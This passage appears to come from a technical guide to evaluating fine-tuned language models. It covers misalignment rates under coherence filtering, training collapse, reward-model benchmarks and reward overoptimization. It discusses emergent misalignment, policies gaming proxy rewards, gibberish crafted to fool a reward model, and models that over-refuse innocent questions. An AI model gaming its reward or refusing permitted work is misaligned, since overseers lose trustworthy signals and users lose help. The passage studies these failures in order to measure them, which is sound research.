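Y looks worse by the usual formula and better over all answers. Yet the two models could be equally likely to give a misaligned answer when they respond coherently to the same kind of question. Suppose half of the questions ask for advice, and both models give misaligned answers in 10% of their coherent responses to those questions and 2% of their coherent responses to the rest. X is coherent on 950 answers to each kind, which gives 95 + 19 = 114 misaligned answers. Y is coherent on 750 answers to advice questions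 but only 250 of the others, which gives 75 + 5 = 80. Y's rate among coherent answers is higher only because more of those answers are to advice questions, and its rate over all answers is lower because so many of its answers are incoherent.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, induced misalignment in a model by adding a particular pattern to its internal activations at increasing strengths. At high strengths the model's coherence collapsed, and the two denominators gave conflicting results for how misalignment changed. Nadaf reports both rates, each with the coherence next to it.

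### Why researchers filter, and what the filter justifies

The argument for a cut-off is good. A judge asked whether nonsense is aligned with human values may give it a low score, but nonsense is not evidence of harmful intent. Without a cut-off, any fine-tuning that damaged a model badly enough could be reported as having made it malicious. Saxena and Nadaf both filter to count harmful answers and not broken ones.

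This justifies keeping gibberish out of the numerator, but not removing it from the denominator. Haseeb and Tahir keep it in the denominator. Their choice has the opposite weakness, because a model that writes only gibberish gets a misalignment rate of 0%. An intervention could then seem to fix a model's misalignment when it only made the model incoherent.

In one experiment, researchers replaced the output of five small components in each of three misaligned models with the output of the same components in the original model. Misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9%, from 50.7% to 12.5% and from 41.7% to 11.1% of all answers. An increase in incoherent answers can't explain these drops, because the number of coherent answers rose in all three models, for example from 118 to 132 out of 144 in the second. Misaligned answers also fell as a share of coherent answers, from about 51% to 29%,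 62% to 14% and 53% to 12%.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested the effect of filtering on a larger scale. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 data sets and measured the change in eight kinds of harmful behaviour. Coherence fell in every model, by 26.5 percentage points on average in Qwen3 8B. They warn that the answers left after filtering may be a skewed subset. When they recomputed each change using only items they could score both before and after fine-tuning, the results correlated perfectly with the originals.

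So the mismatch between the two sets of items did not affect the rankings. The correlation could still be perfect if every change had shrunk by the same proportion. The check also can't show how a model would have behaved on the items it could no longer answer coherently.

They also tried coherence cut-offs of 30, 50 and 70 with five alignment thresholds. The order of the eight models never changed by more than a few swaps between close neighbours, but the models ranged from almost no change to more than half of the largest possible change. Two conditions with rates of 5.9% and 4.5% could change places much more easily. In one of Gupta and colleagues' tests, counting answers that scored exactly 30 for alignment as misaligned raised a model's rate from 27% to 42%. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each, instead of taking its most likely score, gave 33%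 whether or not a score of exactly 30 counted as misaligned.

Refusals need the same care, because a refusal may be the right response to a harmful request. A model that training has made more cautious will refuse more often, so excluding refusals would remove many of its safest answers from the denominator. Domingues and colleagues keep refusals when testing for behaviours such as giving dangerous instructions, where refusing is the safe response, and exclude them when the judge needs an answer to compare with a known fact.

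### When a comparison is void

The team should write down before sampling what would make the comparison void as a test of the labels. Three conditions are reasonable:

- One model has collapsed, so the result concerns the stability of its training.
- The winner depends on how the team counts unreadable answers.
- The starting model's text is unreadable too, which points to the evaluation software. The team should fix it and sample again before retraining anything.

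Model B has not collapsed, since 60% of its answers are readable. But it beats Model A with a 60% win rate if the team drops the unreadable answers, and loses with 36% if the team counts them as losses, so the team can't tell from this comparison whose labels are better. The team can still use the comparison to choose between the two models as they are, and it should choose A.

*CIGPO* (2026) trained models to search for evidence and answer questions, using either its own method or GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average. The GRPO model collapsed. At steps 150 to 200, none of its outputs had a usable format or retrieved any evidence, and by step 200 no answer scored above its group's average, so training had no signal to repair the model. With the new method, 88% to 96% of outputs had a valid format,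 which is good evidence that it was more stable in this experiment. But GRPO's scores at those steps can't show how well it answers questions when training hasn't collapsed.

The factor under study may itself have caused the collapse, perhaps because a language model's labels make training less stable. One run per condition can't show this, because collapse can vary between supposedly identical runs. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) describes eight runs with identical code and different seeds, of which five collapsed. In another case, a run collapsed on one type of graphics card but not on another. These were world models, which learn to predict how an environment responds to actions, so the rate may not carry over to language models. If it did, and A and B were equally prone to collapse, a comparison with one run of each would have exactly one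 collapse about 47% of the time.

Running more seeds can separate the two explanations. If all four runs of B collapsed and none of the four runs of A did, a split that extreme would occur about 3% of the time if A and B were equally likely to collapse. The team could then report that B's labels destabilize training at these settings, but it still would not know which labels produce better answers in a stable run.

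### Rerunning the comparison

To find that out, the team has to train both models again. It can use short trial runs to look for a change that keeps B readable, such as a lower learning rate, fewer steps or an added likelihood term. It should then retrain A with the same change instead of reusing the old A, so that the labels remain the only difference.

If the team tunes each condition separately, the rules for equal tuning still apply, and the shared selection rule should also reject any run with too many unreadable answers. Requiring at least 98% of answers to be readable would be reasonable if the starting model does at least that well. The team should fix this threshold and the maximum number of reruns in advance. Otherwise, it could keep retraining until it got the result it wanted.

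Comparing earlier checkpoints from the original runs takes less compute than retraining. If B's outputs were still readable at step 200, the team can compare checkpoints from step 200 or earlier, preferably at matched KL.

A rerun is also a chance to check whether the data sets differ in some other way. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to undo the misalignment, and the model then seemed to resist further risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, risky training could misalign the model again.

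The report on the rerun should include the original failure, how many runs collapsed in each condition, and what the team changed. For every surviving run it should give:

- the definition of an unreadable answer, with any cut-off, and the share of answers that met it
- the win rate on pairs where both answers are readable, with the number of pairs
- the win rate with unreadable answers counted as losses
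- the bounds.

Suppose that after the rerun A is readable on 99% of prompts and B on 98%, with both readable on 97%. B wins 54% of the readable pairs. Counting unreadable answers as losses gives B 53.4%, and the bounds on its win rate are 52.4% and 55.4%. B leads by every method of counting, and whether the lead is real now depends mainly on the number of prompts and seeds.

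## Choosing and testing a reward model as a scorer

Once models A and B both write readable text, the team has to find out which model's answers are better, usually on more prompts than people have time to judge. A reward model can score the answers quickly. One with 8 billion parameters takes about eight minutes to score the more than 7,000 responses in RewardBench 2, a test set described below. But a reward model's mistakes can favour one condition, so the team should test it before relying on its scores.

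### Three ways to test a scorer

The simplest test of a reward model is its accuracy on labelled pairs, which is the share of pairs in which it scores the chosen response above the rejected one. Random guessing gives 50%, and noisy labels keep the highest achievable accuracy below 100%.

Best-of-N selection is harder than pairwise comparison. The reward model scores N responses to the same prompt, and the tester checks whether the top-scoring one is correct. If one of four responses is correct, random guessing finds it 25% of the time. A reward model that ranks the correct response above each of the three wrong ones 90% of the time finds it only 73% of the time (0.9³), assuming the comparisons are independent.

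The most relevant test of a reward model is how often it agrees with human votes on the kind of text the team wants to score. *DualEval* (2026), which uses reward models to compare language models, checked two of them against human votes on its own prompts. On 195 pairs of coding answers, a proprietary reward model agreed with the voters 73.9% of the time and a public one 57.3%. On math, the proprietary model agreed 87.5% of the time and the public one 70.8%. The public model might be usable for math, but its coding scores are not much better than guesses.

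### RewardBench and its successor

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, the first general benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 pairs covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Most come from existing test sets, and there is usually a checkable reason for each label. In the coding pairs, for example, the rejected program has a bug.

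RewardBench soon stopped separating good reward models from very good ones. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reported a score of 97.8% for one of their own models. They compared 31 open reward models and found that models scoring over 90% on RewardBench did not consistently do better on newer benchmarks than models scoring about 80%. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 had the same base model or very similar training data.

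*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots, so a reward model's training data is less likely to have included them. Outside the Ties domain, each prompt comes with one correct response and three wrong ones.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response wrong | Source of the label |
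|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | A factual error, often a subtle one | Two language models that agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | It breaks a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program |
| Math | 183 | A wrong answer | Majority vote among sampled answers, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | It mishandles a request that may be harmful | GPT-4o with a rubric, then a manual check |
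| Focus | 495 | It answers a slightly different question | The way the researchers generated the responses |
| Ties | 102 | It is not one of several right answers | Manual check |

The Ties domain tests how far apart a reward model's scores are, as well as their order. One prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow. A reward model might give "red" 5 points, "green" 2 and "brown" 1. Both right answers beat the wrong one, but the gap between "red" and "green" is three times the gap between "green" and "brown". Training on these scores would push a model harder towards always answering "red" than away from wrong answers. The Ties score therefore also depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones.

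The overall score is a plain average of the six domains, so a single Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as a Focus prompt. A team that wants to score factual answers should look at the Factuality column instead.

### Preference Proxy Evaluations

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has two parts. The first contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The answers come from 20 models, and the prompts are in more than 121 languages.

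The second part tests correctness with 2,555 prompts from five existing benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, math, science, coding and instruction following. All the prompts have answers that a program can check. For each prompt, one of four language models wrote 32 responses. The researchers discarded most prompts that the model almost always got right or almost always got wrong.

PPE has twelve metrics, seven of which use the votes. One is accuracy on single votes, while others compare the reward model's ranking of the 20 language models with the voters' ranking. The other five metrics use the correctness data, and three of them come from a best-of-K curve. To draw the curve, the researchers pick the response the reward model scores highest out of K, record how often it is correct, and repeat this for every K from 1 to 32. A good reward model's curve keeps rising. If the curve rises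 and then falls, the larger samples contain wrong answers that the reward model scores too highly.

Every reward model the researchers tested has low accuracy on the votes. In LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, the best reward model gets 66.6% on hard prompts. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably just prefers longer answers, gets 59.8%, slightly more than a reward model with 340 billion parameters. So 60% accuracy on such votes is weak evidence that a scorer can judge anything but length.

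### Current scores and newer benchmarks

Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter models have the best results here on both benchmarks. Their main model scores 84.1% on RewardBench 2, and an experimental version trained on more data scores 86.5%, though only 67.8% on precise instructions. The experimental version scores 79.8% on PPE's votes. Its training pairs came from public data, and PPE's votes are public too, so it might have been trained on some of them. Frick and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest collecting new votes.

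A high-ranking reward model can still give unreasonable scores to strange text. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found gibberish that the 84.1% model scored above GPT-5's answers, when that model ranked first on RewardBench 2.

Recent work such as *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) still uses RewardBench 2 and PPE, but newer benchmarks test whether a reward model can adapt to different people's preferences. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested this ability in 24 reward models on 1,097 cases, and the best model picked the right response only 49.3% of the time. A reward model with a high general score may therefore be a poor scorer for prompts that ask for an unusual style.

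### Do good scores predict good trained models?

Frick and colleagues tested this with full training runs. They took 8,000 prompts and sampled 16 responses to each from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Nine reward models then scored the same responses. For each reward model, the researchers used the top-scoring response as the chosen one and a response at a randomly drawn rank as the rejected one. They trained Llama with DPO on each of the nine data sets and put the resulting models on Chatbot Arena, where they collected 12,190 votes over six days.

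The nine trained models got Arena scores from 1172 to 1216, and the starting model got 1178. The best trained model would beat the worst in about 56% of comparisons, so the choice of reward model made a modest difference. Four scored slightly below the starting model, though by less than the uncertainty in the scores.

Accuracy on PPE's human votes predicted these results best, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers judged each reward model mainly by its accuracy on the kinds of prompt it handled worst, perhaps because training exploits a reward model's weaknesses. Metrics based on ranking the 20 language models had almost no correlation with the results. Reward models that scored higher on RewardBench tended to produce worse chat models.

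With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and picking the best of many metrics inflates the correlation. The negative result for RewardBench is weak evidence about whether it can separate good reward models from bad ones, because the researchers had selected popular reward models with high RewardBench scores. All nine runs also used the same base model and DPO.

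Malik and colleagues examined two uses of a reward model. In the first, they used each of 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on seven sets of tasks, including math, coding and factual questions. The correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and results on these tasks was 0.87. In the second, they used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fine-tuned Llama model, with PPO. The Llama model averaged 54.1 on nine sets of tasks before PPO.

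| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine decent ones, built on Tulu, with matching training prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three poor ones, otherwise the same | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, with other training prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

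The benchmark identified the bad reward models, but among those that scored above about 50, a higher score made almost no difference to the PPO results. The best model after PPO was trained with a reward model that scored only 55.6.

The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at picking responses, yet PPO with them barely improved the policy. Changing the weight of the KL penalty did not fix this. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for PPO should come from the same line of models as the policy, and they advise using a top reward model's recipe to train a new one instead of downloading the top model itself. It is unclear why the mismatch does so much harm. Poor ranking of the policy's early responses is an unlikely explanation, because these reward models did well at choosing among responses from the same Tulu model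 that PPO started from.

Newer benchmarks do not predict training results well either. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a weak rank correlation of 0.37 with results after PPO, though the two benchmarks it is compared with do worse, at 0.03 and 0.14.

### Why equally accurate reward models can teach differently

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, but reinforcement learning also uses the size of the difference. Suppose a policy writes a good answer half the time and a mediocre one the other half. One reward model scores them 0.5 and −0.5, and another scores them 0.01 and −0.01. Both rank the answers correctly. The policy-gradient update that makes the good answer more likely is proportional to the difference in scores, so at the start of training it is 50 times as large with the first reward model.

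Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call the relevant quantity reward variance. For a given prompt, it is the variance of the reward over the responses that the policy writes:

Var(r) = ½ · average of (r(y) − r(y′))², for two responses y and y′ drawn independently from the policy.

In the example, the variance is 0.25 for the first reward model and 0.0001 for the second. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as Var(r)^(−1/3), with the variance averaged over the training prompts. The same bound applies to raising the true reward, however accurate the reward model is. Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by ten would also raise their variance, so the variances of two reward models are comparable only if their scores are on a common scale.

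The variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may separate good essays from bad ones clearly but give nearly the same score to everything a weak model writes. So the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another.

To test the theory, the researchers trained Pythia 2.8B with reinforcement learning and used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. Its variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for five ordinary reward models. Those five ranked 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly. The true reward rose significantly more slowly with the perfectly accurate model than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on an imperfect reward model worked better than training on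 ArmoRM itself.

After one pass, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy alone was negative, partly because the comparison included the artificial perfect ranker. Accuracy still matters. In another experiment, training with the highest-variance public reward model raised that model's own score the most, but the model was inaccurate and true reward did not rise accordingly. Less accurate reward models are also usually more prone to overoptimization.

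Reward variance can't explain the results of the PPE training runs. The reward models in those runs only ranked responses to make DPO pairs, so the size of the score differences had no effect.

Two reward models can also reach the same verdicts for different reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before choosing a response. Two of these, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, had almost identical accuracy on three benchmarks. On a pairwise version of RewardBench 2, for example, they scored 88.5% and 87.9%. The researchers used each to train Qwen3 8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

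RRM-32B often picked the right response for a bad reason, such as preferring sympathetic advice because it used bullet points. On one benchmark, 59% of its correct verdicts had reasoning that did not match a reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. When a verdict counted as correct only if its reasoning also matched, scores correlated with training results at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, several of which the researchers had trained to do well on this measure, and Gemini 3 Pro judged the reasoning. But the two training runs alone show that benchmark accuracy can miss a serious fault.

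### Training and evaluation need different scorers

A reward model used for training has to tell better responses from worse ones within a single policy, and keep doing so as the policy changes to get higher scores. A reward model used for evaluation scores finished text from several models. It can work well even if it is often wrong about individual responses, as long as its mistakes don't favour one of the models.

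LMArena suggests that accuracy may be the better guide for training and rank correlation for evaluation. Four reward models from the PPE experiment illustrate the difference. The first two columns of figures are for hard prompts.

| Reward model | Accuracy on single votes | Correlation with voters' ranking of 20 models | Arena score of the model trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 67% | 0.93 | 1216 |
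| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 57% | 0.95 | 1173 |

The Skywork reward model was the least accurate, and training with it brought no improvement, but it ranked the 20 models almost exactly as the voters did. Many of its errors must have cancelled out over thousands of comparisons.

Errors that favour one model do not cancel, so a more accurate scorer can still pick the wrong winner. Suppose people prefer model B's answer to model A's on 60% of prompts. A scorer that agrees with people on 65% of prompts, with its errors spread at random, will give B a win rate of 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 53%, which understates B's lead but still puts B ahead. A second scorer agrees with people on 85% of prompts, but all its errors favour longer answers from A, so it gives B a win rate of 60% − 15% = 45% and wrongly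 puts A ahead.

A high rank correlation on 20 very different models doesn't rule out this problem for A and B. Because A and B share a starting model, they may differ much less in quality than in length or style.

### A procedure for choosing a scorer

1. Exclude every reward model that helped to train A or B. This covers models that supplied the reward, labelled pairs or selected checkpoints, and also models that learned from the same labels. For example, one widely used training set, the Tulu preference mix, consists of 270,000 judgments by GPT-4o. If GPT-4o labelled the pairs for condition B, a reward model trained on that set would probably share its tastes and favour B. A scorer trained on the human labels from condition A would have the opposite bias.

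2. Use benchmarks to make a shortlist. The team should check the domains closest to its own prompts, reject models with a serious weakness there, and ignore differences of a few points. It should also prefer a scorer built on a different base model from A and B. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model, which could help whichever of A and B had changed less in training. This is the reverse of their advice for PPO.

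3. Test the shortlist on outputs from A and B. People compare the two models' answers to about 200 prompts that are not in the final test, with at least two people judging each pair so that the team knows how often they agree. At an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 3 points. The team should also compare B's win rate according to the scorer with its win rate according to people. If the scorer gives 45% and people give 60%, the scorer is biased against B, however accurate it is overall. Repeating the comparison for pairs in which A's answer is longer, and then for those in which B's is, can reveal whether length is the cause.

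4. Check the scorer on unreadable text. The collapsed run of B provides real examples, and the team can add loops, shuffled words, empty answers and good answers that end in repetition. Each should score below a readable answer to the same prompt. If more than one or two in a hundred do not, the team should find another scorer. Even a scorer that passes may fail on a kind of gibberish that nobody tried, so the team should still count unreadable answers as losses itself.

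5. Fix the choice before scoring the final test, and compare A's and B's scores prompt by prompt. Counting wins keeps a few extreme scores from deciding the result. If the team instead converts score differences into probabilities, it also needs to check that they are calibrated, meaning that B really wins about 70% of the comparisons in which the scorer gives it a 70% chance. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that accurate reward models tend to be better calibrated, but not always.

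6. Score everything again with a second reward model that has a different base model and different training labels. If the two disagree about the winner, the team should have people compare more of the answers instead of averaging the scores.

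## How reward-model scores go wrong under optimization

Training a language model to maximize a reward model's score raises that score whether or not the answers get better. A team that then reports the same score as its result has mostly shown that the optimizer worked. Researchers call the score that training maximizes the proxy reward, and a more trusted score, such as human ratings, the gold reward. In overoptimization, the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls.

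A team that trains with DPO is also optimizing against a reward model if it uses one to pick the best checkpoint or the best of several answers.

### Why high scores contain errors

Even random errors in a reward model inflate the score of an answer chosen for having the highest score. Suppose a policy writes 16 answers to a prompt, and each answer's score is its true quality plus an unrelated error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the top-scoring answer scores about 2.5 points above a typical one, but its quality is only about 1.25 points higher. The other 1.25 points are error, because choosing the highest score favors overrated answers as well as good ones.

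Here quality still rises as selection gets stronger, at half the rate of the score. Quality can fall if the errors depend on the kind of text the model writes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, the reward model may give longer answers higher scores everywhere. A policy trained on those scores can then write answers far longer than any in that data, where extra length no longer helps. They expect errors of this kind to be the main cause of the declines they measured.

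### Human ratings that fell while the reward rose

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used human judgments to measure such a decline. They trained a reward model on labellers' choices between summaries of Reddit posts, then used PPO to train several policies against it with KL penalties of different strengths. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with those written by the people who posted. Light training improved the summaries, but with heavier training labellers liked them less, even as the reward model predicted that they would like them more. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

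A metric can also become less reliable when nobody trains on it. ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on samples from models without preference training. On samples from the preference-trained model, it agreed about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, while the reward models still agreed with labellers 62% of the time. A scorer's accuracy on the starting model's text therefore doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on the trained model's text.

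### Measuring the decline with a gold reward model

Measuring the decline in detail requires many human labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and defined its scores as the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of those pairs. Then they optimized a policy against each proxy and measured the gold reward of the policy's outputs.

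One of their two ways of optimizing was best-of-n sampling, with the proxy picking from the policy's responses. No training takes place, but the distribution of outputs still moves away from the original policy, by

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

If a response outscores a share u of possible responses, best-of-n selection multiplies its probability by n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected responses gives the KL divergence from the original policy, log n − (n−1)/n. This is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats, for best-of-16 and about 5.9 nats for best-of-1,000. If the policy often produces identical responses, the true figure is lower.

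The other way was reinforcement learning with PPO. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward over the initial policy followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the gains shrink as d grows. (This β is unrelated to the β in DPO.) Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold reward then peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about best-of-147. The gain there is 1 point, and best-of-16 already gains 0.9.

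For reinforcement learning, the peak is where log d = α/β − 1. If α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.5, which is a KL divergence of about 20 nats. The table also includes an invented proxy reward that rises by 1.2 points per unit of d, because the real proxy scores grew roughly in proportion to d.

| KL from initial policy | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 nats | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 20 nats | 5.4 | 1.8 |
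| 100 nats | 12.0 | 0.8 |
| 148 nats | 14.6 | 0.0 |

Someone who saw only the proxy reward would choose the last policy, which is no better than the initial one.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. This makes it more convincing than a curve fitted to all the data afterwards. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Rafailov and colleagues later fitted the same formula to the win rates of their DPO-type models.

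Larger reward models suffered less from overoptimization, as did those trained on more data. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. In their paper on gibberish, Zhang and colleagues report the effects of reward-model size and training data backwards. Policy size mattered little. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

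Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence, so it worked much like stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Comparing two DPO runs at equal KL can be informative, but comparing a DPO run with best-of-n that way would be misleading.

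### How much optimization the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the amount of preference data to these laws. In their model, the gold rewards of possible responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A data set of M comparisons covers at most 2M responses, and a policy can do no better than pick the best of those that fit the prompt. The best of m random draws from a normal distribution is only about σ√(2 log m) above average. The KL budget K, the furthest the policy may move from its starting point, imposes a separate limit of σ√(2K). The largest possible gain is therefore roughly

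σ · √(2 · min(K, log(pM))),

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

This suggests a KL budget of about log(pM). With M = 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the budget is log 3,000, or about 8 nats. Ten times as much data would raise it to 10.3 nats but increase the largest possible gain by only 13%. Nobody knows p for a real data set, so the formula is more useful for estimating how the budget should grow with the data than for setting its size.

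The formula also predicts that the gold reward will plateau rather than decline. The proof uses an ideal proxy that scores each response by its expected gold reward given the data, and optimizing such a proxy never lowers the gold reward. The declines that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from reward models whose scores differ from this expected reward.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward grew with √(log M), and the fit explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost as well. The tests only selected or reweighted existing responses and used no human labels, so it is uncertain how well the formula describes a full training run.

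### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

A reward model can make much larger errors than these smooth curves suggest. Zhang and colleagues used two searches to find gibberish that received high scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model on RewardBench 2.

| Text | Mean score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 |
| Gibberish from the first search | +33.64 |
| Gibberish from the second search | +43.78 |

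In the second search, all 800 responses outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. A related reward model built on Qwen3 had the same weakness, with mean scores of +16.86 and +14.81 for gibberish and +8.12 for GPT-5's answers.

A high score therefore doesn't prove that a text is readable, even if the scorer does well on benchmarks. Testing the scorer on random tokens would not have revealed the problem, because they got low scores. Testing it on short samples could also have missed the problem. When Zhang and colleagues cut the gibberish from the first search to 1,792 tokens, it scored about +7, but at the full 2,048 tokens it scored above +30. The separate readability check is still necessary, as it was for Li and colleagues' collapsed run.

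It is less clear how much a deliberate search reveals about ordinary training. The search had no KL penalty and could reach strings that a normal model would almost never write. Suppose the starting model gives each token of such a string a probability of about 1 in 22,000, or a negative log-probability of 10 nats. A policy that reliably wrote 2,000 of these tokens would have a KL divergence of about 20,000 nats from the starting model. Even at a weight of 0.01, the KL penalty would be 200 points, far more than the 26 by which the best gibberish beat GPT-5's answers. Loops are a greater danger because each repetition makes the next more predictable, so the penalty for continuing is small.

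Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, used the same Qwen3-based reward model that gave the gibberish high scores, but for ordinary training. They trained an already fine-tuned 106-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for overlong answers, and kept the checkpoint from iteration 29. With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard v2 rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. So a reward model with a severe weakness can still be useful for a short, restrained run, though this is only one run and a longer one might have gone wrong.

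### Scoring with a reward model that training never used

The main remedy is to score the outputs with a held-out reward model, one not used in training. An answer that scores highly only because of a quirk in the training reward model should then lose its advantage.

Chang and colleagues plot a "held-out" reward that uses Arena-Hard prompts but the same reward model as in training. Such a curve can show whether the gains carry over to new prompts, but it can also keep rising during overoptimization because the reward model is the same. They therefore relied on the separate judge for their results.

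*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) compares its own method with several others for balancing harmlessness against helpfulness in whatever proportion a user chooses. It then rescores the same answers with reward models that had not been used in training. The paper's method stayed ahead, but Rewards-in-Context fell well behind the methods based on reinforcement learning. Rewards-in-Context learns by imitating answers labelled with their reward scores, which may tie it closely to the reward models that produced those scores. However, it already had the lowest of five results on one summary measure under the training reward models, so the new reward models may only have widened an existing gap.

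The rescoring also exposed a fault shared by all the methods. When users gave most of the weight to harmlessness, models trained on HH-RLHF refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model gave these refusals positive scores, while the held-out one gave them negative scores. The difference in sign is weak evidence on its own, because each reward model's zero is arbitrary. But the held-out model also gave lower harmlessness scores overall to models told to put harmlessness first, and it is clearly right about the yogurt refusal. Comparing the methods by training reward could not have revealed the fault, because they had all learned it from the same reward model.

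### Errors that reward models share

Held-out reward models often share some of the training reward model's errors. In the earlier example with 16 answers, the training reward model scores its top pick 2.5 points above a typical answer, but the true lead is 1.25. If half of the error variance is common to all reward models trained on similar data, a held-out model scores the same pick about 1.9 points above a typical answer, which removes only half of the exaggeration.

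In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much it matters whether reward models come from the same pretraining run. They pretrained a T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy into five reward models per task. For a given size and task, the 25 resulting reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out data. But when one of them was used to pick the best of several answers, reward models from other pretraining runs scored the picks much lower than reward models from the same run did. Given the same 16 answers, two reward models from different runs gave their highest scores to different answers more than half the time.

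A held-out reward model built on the same pretrained model as the one used in training is likely to overrate the policy. But using a different pretrained model does not remove errors that come from the preference labels. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same labels. Because it might share the smaller models' errors, they also used a language model judge that had not seen those labels.

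If two reward models agree on the starting model's answers but increasingly disagree on the trained model's, at least one has become less reliable. In one set of summarization runs, reward models agreed less about the trained model's outputs as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

### What ensembles can and cannot fix

An ensemble combines several reward models into one score, so an error in any one model has less effect. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds, using a gold reward model in place of human judges. In some experiments, they made a quarter of the training labels wrong to imitate disagreement between human labellers.

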